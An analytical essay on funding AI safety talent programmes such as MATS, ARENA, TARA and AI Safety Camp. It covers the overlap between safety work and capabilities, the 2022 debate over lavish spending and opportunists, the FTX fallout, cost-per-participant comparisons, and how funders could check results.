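People who stay in safety can also make AI more powerful. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from January 2026, Kidd said "all safety work is capabilities work". He and the interviewer discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made models much more useful and helped start the boom that followed ChatGPT.

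Kidd was unsure whether that method had sped up AI unnecessarily. He thought someone else would soon have developed it, and that the safety field was then too small to have achieved much during a delay. Better models also made new kinds of safety research possible. He saw no practical way to avoid the overlap, short of a secret laboratory with enormous resources and completely loyal staff.

A commenter on Bergal's essay had a related worry about methods that make today's models reliable but won't work on much more capable ones. Companies might use these methods to justify giving AI more important tasks, and always go slightly further than the methods can support. If that happens, the number of alumni in safety jobs will be a poor measure of whether a programme has reduced the risk.

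### Field-building and the founding of the AI companies

The most serious charge came from another commenter on Bergal's essay, who argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from earlier efforts to get people interested in catastrophic risks from AI. The commenter concluded that field-building has probably done much more harm than good if these companies count as results of it, but said it wasn't clear that they should.

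The few exceptional alumni who account for much of a programme's benefit can also do exceptional harm. The MATS break-even estimates are for typical researchers and don't cover someone who starts a company that speeds up the whole industry.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement. That movement had warned about the risks for years, tried to solve the problem, and been one of the few sources of ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but also found it quite plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

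Bergal gave a similar reply with more confidence. She doubted that the companies had sped up AI enough to remove much useful preparation time, and thought that without the movement people would be facing the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expected any such effect to be much smaller in future, because AI now attracts enormous interest and investment from people with no connection to safety programmes. This last point is her strongest, because one more engineer mattered a great deal to a small laboratory in 2015 but matters much less to an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The point strengthens the case for future programmes, but does not show whether earlier ones did more good than harm.

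Habryka mainly objected to treating all field-building as one thing, because he thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His short test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. By this test, a journalism fellowship would usually do better than a bootcamp whose graduates mostly want jobs at AI companies. Habryka didn't claim that the test could sort every case, and the same fellowship can lead to both kinds of career. The test still gives donors a reason to ask where alumni work and what their employers reward, as well as how many alumni there are.

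80,000 Hours accepts that field-building can send people into harmful work, but thinks this is much rarer than good outcomes. It argues that programmes mostly prompt people to think about their careers instead of forcing them down one path, and that people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them. Those reasons fit careers advice better than a paid fellowship, which gives people skills and contacts they can use anywhere. Rare harm can also outweigh the good if a single case is bad enough. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who think most current safety work is harmful support the kinds they think are beneficial.

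Funders will sometimes disagree about whether a programme is harmful. Suppose ten of them independently assess a harmful proposal, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving it. If any one of them can fund it alone, it has a 65% chance of going ahead. If any one of them can veto a good proposal, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, it also has a 65% chance of being blocked. MacAskill thought that effective altruists more often made the second mistake, and recommended following the majority view. With ten independent judges, a majority would almost never be wrong. But he also observed that the major funders communicate closely, which makes them more likely to all make the same mistake.

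## Extravagance, opportunism and what high spending buys

Even if funders agreed on which programmes are harmful, they would still have to decide how generously to fund the good ones. People inside effective altruism argued about this in spring 2022, when FTX's fortune had made grants unusually easy to get. They had four complaints about free spending:

- Programmes pay more than they need to for the results they get.
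- Generous terms attract people who want the money and don't care about the cause.
- People who depend on a funder find it harder to notice when the funder is wrong.
- Lavish spending looks bad to outsiders.

A programme can deserve one of these complaints without deserving the others. For example, housing participants together might double what they learn and still look like a free holiday, while a cheap online course might look frugal and teach almost nothing.

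### The debate about free spending

George Rosenfeld, a member of the movement, wrote about appearances and judgement in April 2022. He thought the spending was probably very good overall, but found himself defending it more often than he defended the movement's ideas. Critics, including some committed members of student groups, asked him whether a charity should pay for transatlantic flights to a conference or send privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend.

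Rosenfeld worried that money could distort people's judgement. He gave the example of a first-year student who reads a free book, becomes curious, and learns that organisations will pay her to run a university group and fly her to conferences. She then has little reason to look for holes in the argument. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who weren't convinced that the long-term future should take priority but followed the money anyway. He thought this was especially dangerous in work where results are slow and hard to see, which is true of much AI safety work.

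Rosenfeld also passed on a friend's reminder that about $5,000 can save a life elsewhere, along with suggestions such as choosing cheaper hotels and booking flights earlier. By that standard, the $40,800 spent on a place at MATS could save about eight lives elsewhere, so a donor should want each part of that spending to achieve something.

Frugality can also put people off. One reader said that the movement's reluctance to pay for retreats and good salaries had made him doubt that it took its ideals seriously. Another, who hired staff, said candidates asked why such important work didn't pay far above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much. Low pay also shuts out people with children or without savings. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and the reader who hired staff never heard from people who didn't apply because of the salaries.

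A pseudonymous forum user made the complaint about opportunists in *The vultures are circling* (CitizenTen, 2022). CitizenTen knew of 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and had heard of online groups that shared tips for gaming grant applications. According to the post, people were boasting that they only had to pretend to care about the right subject. But CitizenTen wrote that this had "yet to become an actual problem", and admitted in the comments that the evidence was hearsay and anecdote.

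The concern is still reasonable, because more money makes selection harder. Suppose 2% of applicants only want the money and have rehearsed well enough to be twice as likely to get in as sincere applicants. They take about 4% of the places. If a larger stipend raises their share of applicants to 20%, they take a third of the places, even though the interviewers are as good as before. CitizenTen nevertheless opposed safer grants, loyalty tests and giving less to young people, arguing that each would drive away some of the best applicants.

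In May 2022, Ben Kuhn argued that opportunists do damage beyond the money they take. He thought a movement that lost half of its funding to them would achieve less than half as much, because people who care only about their own advancement tend to be better at gaining power than people who also care about the work. Opportunists prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they hide information that would make them look bad. Honest people then find the place unpleasant and leave. Kuhn expected that, without countermeasures, the opportunists' share would rise towards 100%, as he thought it did among managers in many large companies.

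Kuhn's evidence was thin, consisting of second-hand remarks about easy money and one large-grant recipient's admission that their project barely fitted the donor's aims. Readers replied that a first grant may be easy to get but later ones require results, and that funders still rejected many committed people. One reader thought the real danger was that, even among sincere people, those most willing to flatter and network may end up with the most influence.

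For talent programmes, Kuhn's argument applies more to staff than to participants. A participant who pretends to care about AI safety wastes a place but controls no budget. Some alumni later become grantmakers, though, and someone who was pretending could do more harm in that role.

MacAskill's call for "judicious ambition", in *EA and the current funding situation*, was part of the same debate, which largely stopped when FTX collapsed in November 2022. In December 2025, a forum user called jenn argued in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* that the movement had never worked out what abundant money does to a community that relies on trust. She thought it needed to resume the discussion because Anthropic's employees were about to become rich. She added that the old habits had never really gone away, and quoted a 2024 complaint by the blogger Ozy that some showy spending seemed to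 be about status rather than doing good.

A commenter replying to jenn worried less about students feigning interest to get a free trip than about how the money could affect organisations' judgement and reputation. Many new donors will still own shares in AI companies, so charities that hope for their money may avoid supporting a pause in AI development, or stop writing about it. Critics could also portray organisations that accept the money as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. The commenter's priority seems right for AI safety, where a fellowship's donors can influence which research topics and employers look respectable to hundreds of newcomers.

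Another commenter saw no need for a big discussion, because the money might never arrive and rich donors would probably choose their own charities. But donors who choose for themselves can attract opportunists too. *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* returned to CitizenTen's warning after an article predicted $37 billion to $100 billion in new philanthropic money. It described newcomers who treat the work as just another job as acceptable, but expressed fear that such a public announcement would attract scammers.

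### FTX, Atlas and Wytham Abbey

The FTX Future Fund, the part of FTX's charitable foundation concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, tried to give money away unusually fast. It opened in late February 2022 and had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, by its first public update that summer. More than 100 people outside its staff received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, from which they could recommend grants. The Future Fund checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours.

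The Future Fund was more careful with its open call for applications. According to *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, two people reviewed every application, and at least two more experts reviewed most of the successful ones. In the same piece, the Future Fund said it hadn't funded much community building. Its summer figures listed $34 million under effective altruism, more than under any other heading, though some of this may not have been for recruitment.

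The small grants that people joked about made up less than 2% of the Future Fund's total. It made 119 grants of under $50,000, totalling about $2 million, while its 41 largest grants and investments came to $109 million. Even if every small grant had gone to an opportunist, the direct loss would have been minor. Critics worried about waste should therefore have looked first at the large grants. Assessing Kuhn's problem required looking at who was choosing the recipients.

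FTX had funded its philanthropy with money stolen from customers, and its bankruptcy estate sought to recover the gifts. *EV updates* reports that Effective Ventures' two charities, which housed projects such as 80,000 Hours, repaid $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX in 2022. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) reports that the British charity's share was $4.3 million. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on catastrophic risks, also returned all its money from FTX. The recoveries extended well beyond effective altruism. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford University had promised to return its FTX gifts, which totalled about $5.5 million according to a lawsuit.

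The loss of FTX money hurt individuals in other ways. One person had quit her job and moved to another country because of an FTX grant, and then had to pay to move back. A forum commenter guessed that hundreds of people might have changed careers in ways that made sense only while the money lasted. When it disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the same funding as before FTX. A fellowship can expose its alumni to the same risk if one donor is likely to pay most of their later salaries.

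The FTX grant money was stolen regardless of how good the projects it funded were, so the case isn't evidence that the grants were wasteful or that closer scrutiny of applicants would have prevented the loss. Slower spending would have left more of the money in the bank, where the estate could recover it more easily. It would also have harmed fewer people who had planned around the money.

The Atlas Fellowship is a better test of whether a programme paid too much. It gave school pupils a $50,000 scholarship, which CitizenTen described as having no strings attached, and CAIS's cost model included a ten-day programme. Over those ten days, the scholarship comes to $5,000 a day, compared with about $180 a day for a MATS fellow in summer 2026. A scholarship isn't a wage, but an applicant deciding whether to feign interest has an obvious reason to treat it as one.

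The scholarship also cost more than a full place at MATS, which cost $40,800, although a pupil takes much longer to become useful. If 20% of pupils eventually did safety work that they wouldn't otherwise have done, the scholarships alone would cost $250,000 for each pupil who did. Under the mixed forecast of AI timelines, a pupil has three expected usable years, so each usable year would cost about $83,000, compared with about $31,000 for MATS.

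These calculations count only work on AI safety, although Atlas also had other aims. They are an argument against large cash gifts to people who are years away from a job, but have much less bearing on stipends for adults who give up three months' pay. FTX's collapse doesn't seem to have determined what happened to Atlas either. A note in *habryka's quick takes*, a thread by Oliver Habryka, says that the Effective Ventures settlement would not leave Atlas with a budget shortfall.

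Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, became the best-known symbol of extravagance. Effective Ventures bought it in 2022 for about £15 million as a conference venue, using a grant from Open Philanthropy, and announced in 2024 that it would sell it. The purchase price overstates the cost, because an owner can recover much of it by selling. At a 5% return, £15 million would have earned about £1.5 million over two years, so owning the house cost at least that much, plus upkeep. If the house sold for a third less than its purchase price, the owner would lose another £5 million.

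Whatever its final cost, the purchase damaged the movement's image more than most grants of that size would have. Rosenfeld had warned that a single misstep by one funder could attract headlines. But the purchase of a manor house is weak evidence of what training costs, because a programme that wants people to live and work together can rent rooms.

### Cheap and expensive formats

Training programmes differ far more in price than in length. The table gives the cost per participant in US dollars. The figure for TARA, a part-time course in Australia, uses a mid-2025 exchange rate, and the AI Safety Camp figure comes from Arb's estimates.

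| Programme | Format | Cost per participant | What the money mainly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | 14 Saturdays and home study | about $580 | A remote teaching assistant and running costs |
| AI Safety Camp | Part-time online projects | about $1,200 to $1,500 | Organisers who help project leaders find teams |
| ARENA | Five weeks in London | about $11,500 to $17,000 | Teaching, travel, accommodation and meals |
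| MATS, early 2026 | 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London | $40,800 | Stipend, computing, housing and supervision |

TARA taught parts of ARENA's curriculum to people in Sydney and Melbourne who couldn't leave their jobs, studies or families. It chose 21 people from 46 applicants, and 19 finished. On average, these 19 put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum on their own at 41.8%. If they were right, about eight would have finished without the course, so it produced about 11 extra completions for about $12,200, or $1,100 each.

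The true cost per extra completion is probably higher. Participants estimated their chance of finishing the whole ARENA curriculum, which is longer than the course they had just finished because TARA left out reinforcement learning. TARA also had volunteer organisers and free venues. But even if a similar cohort needed $30,000 for paid organisers, it would cost about $2,000 per participant, less than a fifth of ARENA's lowest estimated price.

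Completing a course matters only if it leads to further research or work in AI safety. One TARA participant accepted an offer from a research programme, and three found part-time safety roles that TARA attributes to their projects. If TARA caused all four outcomes, each cost about $3,000, though a part-time role may involve only a few hours a week. TARA and ARENA are hard to compare because they admitted different people and counted different outcomes, although TARA's results look much better. By the last day of ARENA's bootcamp, only three of its 55 participants had entered a hiring process because of it.

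The comparison with MATS is stricter because each new researcher costs MATS at least $40,800, even if none of its fellows would have worked in AI safety without it. AI Safety Camp's estimated range is lower, at $12,000 to $30,000. If a more realistic 20% of MATS fellows would not otherwise have worked in the field, each new researcher costs $204,000 and must be worth at least seven times as much as one of the camp's for MATS to be the better buy.

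That is possible, since MATS fellows work with leading researchers, produce papers during the fellowship and may find good jobs sooner. The camp's results in this comparison also include people who later needed an expensive fellowship. One former participant, who also attended MATS, guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper but found it less useful.

In early 2024, AI Safety Camp had 130 participants working on 26 projects when it said that its next edition might not happen for lack of money. One critic, a grant evaluator, said he had recommended against funding an earlier edition because almost none of its project leaders excited him and they seemed markedly worse than in previous years. Another critic found only two papers from recent camps. The organisers answered that most of the value lies in what people learn and do afterwards, and that the camp exists partly to reach people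 more selective programmes overlook.

A private donor who gave the camp €5,000 said he might never have become a safety researcher without it, and that four of the six people on his team at Apollo Research had attended one of the camps. This is good evidence that some camps helped people who went on to do serious work. It doesn't address the evaluator's doubts, which concerned later camps with different leaders. Even a cheap programme has to keep a reasonable standard, because its participants give it months of their spare time.

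### Housing, stipends and time

The main case for residential programmes is that skilled people's time is worth more than their lodging. An engineer whose time is worth $4,000 a week gives $20,000 of it to a five-week programme. If her housing, meals and travel cost $5,000, the money is well spent as long as being there makes that time at least 25% more productive. For a student whose time is worth $1,000 a week, the residential setting would have to double what he gets out of the course to justify the same spending.

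So the argument is strongest for experienced professionals. But it is based on what participants' time is worth to them or their present employers, whereas an AI safety donor cares mostly about how much safety work they will do. The relevant measure for the donor is how much sooner participants start that work.

TARA's organisers calculated that ARENA's full curriculum would take 25 weeks in their format, so someone who finishes it in five weeks could start work 20 weeks earlier. To a donor who values an additional year of safety work at $100,000 on top of salary, those 20 weeks are worth about $38,500. ARENA costs roughly $10,900 to $16,400 more per participant than TARA, so the extra cost is justified if at least 28% to 43% of its participants begin useful work as soon as they finish and would otherwise have had to wait.

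Few ARENA participants seem to go straight into a job. Only 23% of those in its eighth round had one lined up by the last day. People who go on to a fellowship may not gain time either. Someone who finished a bootcamp in June 2026 and someone who finished 20 weeks later could both have started MATS the following January. Speed alone therefore doesn't justify the higher price, unless ARENA admits more people who are ready to work or employers hire them sooner.

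If AI arrives in two years, though, a 25-week course uses up nearly a quarter of the remaining time. A donor who expects that could reasonably pay for a residential place for someone with a job waiting. But an engineer who can't leave her job may have no realistic alternative to a part-time course.

People may also learn more when they live and work together. The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, which combined five weeks of remote study with a week in Finland, offers some evidence. Its 12 participants were in time zones up to 16 hours apart. The organisers encouraged them to code in pairs, but they did so only a few times, partly because they studied at different speeds and hardly knew one another. ARENA participants code in pairs on most days.

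The organisers thought the benefits of meeting in person were huge, and several participants later said they would have liked to work with others on their projects. This suggests that a remote course has to plan for the contact people get by default when they share a building. About half of the cohort now works in AI safety, though some only part-time. Because there was no comparison group, this doesn't show whether the week in Finland made a difference, or whether five weeks together would have done more.

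Frugality caused its own problems in Finland. The two organisers had other commitments and severely underestimated the work. One paid for computing out of his own pocket, a little at a time, and when the balance ran out during the project week, several participants lost overnight experiments. Some programmes are cheap because their organisers work for free. TARA expects its future courses to cost more because it can't rely on volunteers indefinitely.

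Stipends are harder to justify than housing, because cash is useful to everyone. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without one. If that is still true, a programme that pays 100 fellows $15,000 each gives $450,000 to people who would have come anyway. It spends $1.5 million in total to gain the other 70, or about $21,400 for each of them.

Without the stipend, MATS wouldn't have had 70 empty places, because it turns away most of its applicants and many of them could have taken those places unpaid. The stipend therefore buys the difference in quality between the fellows MATS gets and the ones it would otherwise have had. That difference could be large, because an unpaid fellowship favours people with savings over people with ability, or small, if the next applicants on the list are nearly as good.

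Spending on computing and mentors' time attracts fewer opportunists, because neither is much use to anyone who doesn't want to do the research. The cheaper programmes also asked participants to risk some of their own money. TARA took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to those who finished. The Finnish organisers asked applicants whether they would pay for their own flights, partly to see how committed they were. Both methods discourage opportunists, but they also exclude sincere people who can't afford them, and an airfare excludes more of these people than a small refundable deposit does.

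MATS could learn more from its recent pay rise by asking the winter 2027 fellows, anonymously and once their places were secure, whether they would have come at the old rate. If nearly all of them would have, the extra $1,400 a month made their lives easier but did little to improve the cohort.

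## Who checks the spending

Whether anyone asks the winter fellows that question depends on MATS and on the one funder that supplies nearly all its money. The same goes for most of the missing evidence about talent programmes, such as how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Holding a programme accountable, as this section uses the term, means four things:

- The programme publishes its costs.
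- It measures its results against aims it set beforehand.
- Someone independent does the measuring.
- Poor results end its funding.

### How present practice compares

MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists the donations MATS has received since 2024 by donor and date, and includes its policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. The page covers income but not spending, so a donor can't work out from it what a fellow costs. MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025. If that paid for 200 fellows, the average cost was about $104,000 each, and if it paid for three cohorts of 120, the average was about $58,000. Kidd's figure of $40,800 is a marginal cost, so it is compatible with either average. A donor choosing between MATS and a cheaper programme would still want to know which average is more accurate.

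ARENA states its aims better than most programmes do. It judges each round by whether it found able participants, improved their skills, introduced them to people in the field and sped up their move into it. It also reports unflattering details, including hot bedrooms and a 40-minute commute. But its aims don't include numerical targets. If ARENA said in advance how many participants should have safety jobs a year later, a donor could tell a poor round from a good one.

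Longview Philanthropy says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. But according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it sends the reports on its private funds to donors and doesn't publish them, so outsiders can't compare the predictions with what happened.

Independent measurement is rarer still. The best-known attempt is *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), which Holton and Yagudin wrote for Arb Research. They checked the publication records of 101 people from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI only after attending. Excluding those with earlier research experience left eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. This method is more demanding than surveying alumni about their satisfaction. Their estimates of the cost per new researcher ranged from $6,000 (optimistic) to $60,000 (pessimistic), a wider range than the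 $12,000 to $30,000 that people usually quote.

However, the camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and commented on a draft. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the assessment names one of them as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Arb disclosed these ties and gave the work to Holton, who had none. When a critic complained that the assessment wasn't independent, a former participant agreed that an independent one would be better, but wondered who would have commissioned it.

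AI Safety Camp is also the clearest case of a programme that lost funding after a review. Oliver Habryka turned it down over its weaker project leaders, on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps and considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few of them. The camp lost its grant because of a forecast about its next edition, and the more favourable figures about past participants came afterwards. It survived on small donations and was later raising money for an eleventh edition.

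Organisers sometimes close a programme themselves, as the Center for AI Safety did with the summer course described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. No public example has turned up of a talent programme losing its funding because it missed a target set beforehand.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on its judgement. That fund closed in 2026 when its managers stepped back, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Giving What We Can warns in *Effective Altruism Funds* that its 2023 evaluation doesn't apply to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a different remit. It approached eight potential evaluators and wanted to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026, but couldn't, according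 to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Donors therefore have less outside advice on AI safety funds than they had a year ago, although far more money is coming.

### One funder and the people around it

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures provided about 96% of the cash that MATS received in 2025, up from about 65% in 2024. The real increase may be smaller, because another $1.5 million of the 2024 money came from BERI, which had handled MATS's finances until then and may have been passing on other people's donations. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind about MATS, no other donor currently gives enough to replace it. Some organisations are trying to find other donors, but *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* notes that other money is scarcer.

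Few people decide how to spend this money. The 11 people on Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away about $14 million each in 2025. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed that he spent a third of his time on work other than grants, such as hiring and making introductions. If that is typical, each member of the team has about 1,200 hours a year for grants, or 88 hours for every $1 million. Those hours have to cover finding a project, judging it and seeing how it turned out.

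Grantmakers at other funders have less time per dollar. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, which leaves 40 hours per million dollars. Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026. If they alone handle the $350 million it may give this year, they would have about 20 hours per million.

The people who assess, run and praise these programmes know one another well. The programmes write their own impact reports, and Coefficient Giving ran the surveys that measured how much its own grantees had influenced people's careers. MATS lists a Coefficient Giving programme officer for technical AI safety as a mentor. Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while she worked at Open Philanthropy. Her public case for field-building included supportive comments from four people outside her team. Two were colleagues at Coefficient Giving, one of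 whom had received a career grant from it. The other two help lead Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds.

None of this shows bad faith. The mentor works on a different team from the one that funds MATS, and Bergal said openly who her four supporters were. Coefficient Giving requires grant investigators to disclose close relationships, and acknowledges in its policy that they often have close ties to grantees. It has also tried to make other funders less dependent on it. It once offered EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each of two funds. In a field this small, most people who understand a programme well enough to judge it have some connection with it.

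Honest people in this position can still reach biased conclusions. Suppose 100 people know a programme well and 30 of them think it is wasteful. If all 70 supporters speak up, but 27 of the critics stay quiet because they hope for a grant from the same funder, the public hears from 70 people in favour and three against.

The most important numbers also leave the most room for judgement. A programme's supporter might reasonably guess that 20% of its participants are additional, while a sceptic might guess 10%, and no available evidence rules out either figure.

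### Would experienced grantmakers do better?

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, ended a series of forum posts by attacking how AI safety funders choose their grants. He had looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He thought this mattered because grantmakers normally learn from results, such as whether malaria falls after they fund prevention, but may never know if a paper on AI policy helped.

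He based his remedy on five years of running grant competitions for homelessness services. Applicants there saw the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing project could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. A panel of independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be measured by counting, and the organisers published the results. He urged AI safety funders to write similar rules, and to hire at least ten people with experience in mainstream philanthropy and ten with experience in political advocacy. Grantmakers could overrule the scores if they explained why.

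He had a personal stake, because these funders had rejected his organisation, which had run out of money. But he published two of the rejection letters in full, and neither contains a score or a benchmark. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but it applied them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund did score each application from −5 to +5, but it didn't score individual qualities separately. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* adds, based on conversations with grantmakers, that the large funders don't seem to have a written strategy to judge proposals against. Its author wants funders to hire people to write such strategies.

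The critique is about policy grants, and it is too pessimistic about training in one respect. A talent programme's results are much easier to count than a policy paper's, because funders can check how many alumni work in AI safety a year later. Scoring rules should therefore work better for talent programmes than for policy grants.

One grantmaker replied that fixed targets encourage abuse. A group that earned points for meetings with politicians could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Similarly, a fellowship that earned points for alumni in safety jobs could admit only people who already had offers. The critic proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too. The equivalent for a fellowship would be scoring how much better its fellows do than similar applicants it rejected.

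Other replies were about staffing. Habryka said that very few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers, and that a funder who spends weeks assessing a part-timer may get only a quarter of a full-time employee's work. Another commenter thought experienced grantmakers from other fields could quickly learn about AI safety. The reply was that this might work for judging applications, but knowledge of the field matters more when a funder has to decide which new organisations should exist and find people to run them. Coefficient Giving increasingly works this way.

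Coefficient Giving received more than 1,500 applications for its grantmaking jobs, so readers were sceptical when it still described a shortage of grantmakers. It answered that it only hires people who meet a high standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too. It also can't re-examine every grantee's need for money every few months. One commenter had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier.

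These replies are fairly convincing reasons why funders can't quickly hire 20 experienced people, but weaker reasons to avoid outside checks, because a reviewer who works for three months needs no permanent manager. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor, already brings in people for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants.

### Checks that fit short timelines

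A donor who expects AI within a few years can't wait for a long evaluation, but several useful checks are quick. The table gives their rough costs for a fellowship with 120 places, based on staff time at $75 an hour and half an hour to look up each person's career. The price of an outside reviewer is the critic's estimate for an analyst who writes scoring rules and manages one grant round.

| Check | Delay before donors learn something | Cost |
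|---|---|---|
| Publish the full cost per participant | A few weeks | $3,000 |
| Follow up every participant at 6 and 12 months | 6 and 12 months | $9,000 |
| Track 200 narrowly rejected applicants from past rounds | About a month | $7,500, plus legal advice |
| Release the grant in two stages | None for the first payment | $1,500 for a 20-hour review |
| Hire an outside reviewer | Three months | $50,000 |

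All five together would cost about $71,000, which is less than two MATS places and about 1.5% of the cost of 120. The 20-hour review would also delay about $230,000 of other grants at the field-building team's present pace.

Past applicants are the best place to start, because evaluators can already see what they have done since applying. Following new fellows takes longer to produce useful results. MATS's winter cohort finishes in April 2027, so its six-month results will arrive in October, too late to affect the summer and autumn 2027 cohorts but in time for those of 2028.

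Releasing money in stages can harm a programme if its staff don't know whether they will have jobs next year. A funder could reduce that risk by promising the second payment unless results fall below a level both sides have agreed in writing. That level should allow for chance variation in small groups. If half of a bootcamp's participants typically find safety jobs, a group of 26 will fall below 40% by chance about one time in six. Combining two rounds reduces this to about one in 16. New programmes can begin with a small grant, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to projects at that stage.

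Whether an outside reviewer is worth $50,000 depends on the size of the grant. For a $5 million grant, the review pays for itself if it has a 2% chance of moving the money to something 50% better. For a grant the size of ARENA's in January 2025, the chance would have to be about 10%. The TARA course cost about $12,200 in total, so a separate review would not be worthwhile. Small programmes could instead fill in a one-page form with their costs and alumni outcomes, and a reviewer could compare ten of them at once. Arb also thought it would be more efficient to assess similar programmes together.

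Programmes should keep running while the reviewer works. A three-month pause would take away a sixth of the 1.5 usable years fellows have on the two-year timeline, which is probably more than the review could save.

The funder should choose and pay the reviewer, and agree in advance that the results will be published whatever they are. An evaluation specialist from outside the field could do most of the work, with a few days' help from a technical adviser. Coefficient Giving could easily afford this, but it would be paying for a review of its own past grants. Anthropic's newly rich employees have fewer past grants to defend, so they could commission a more independent review, at least of programmes that don't train people for jobs at Anthropic.
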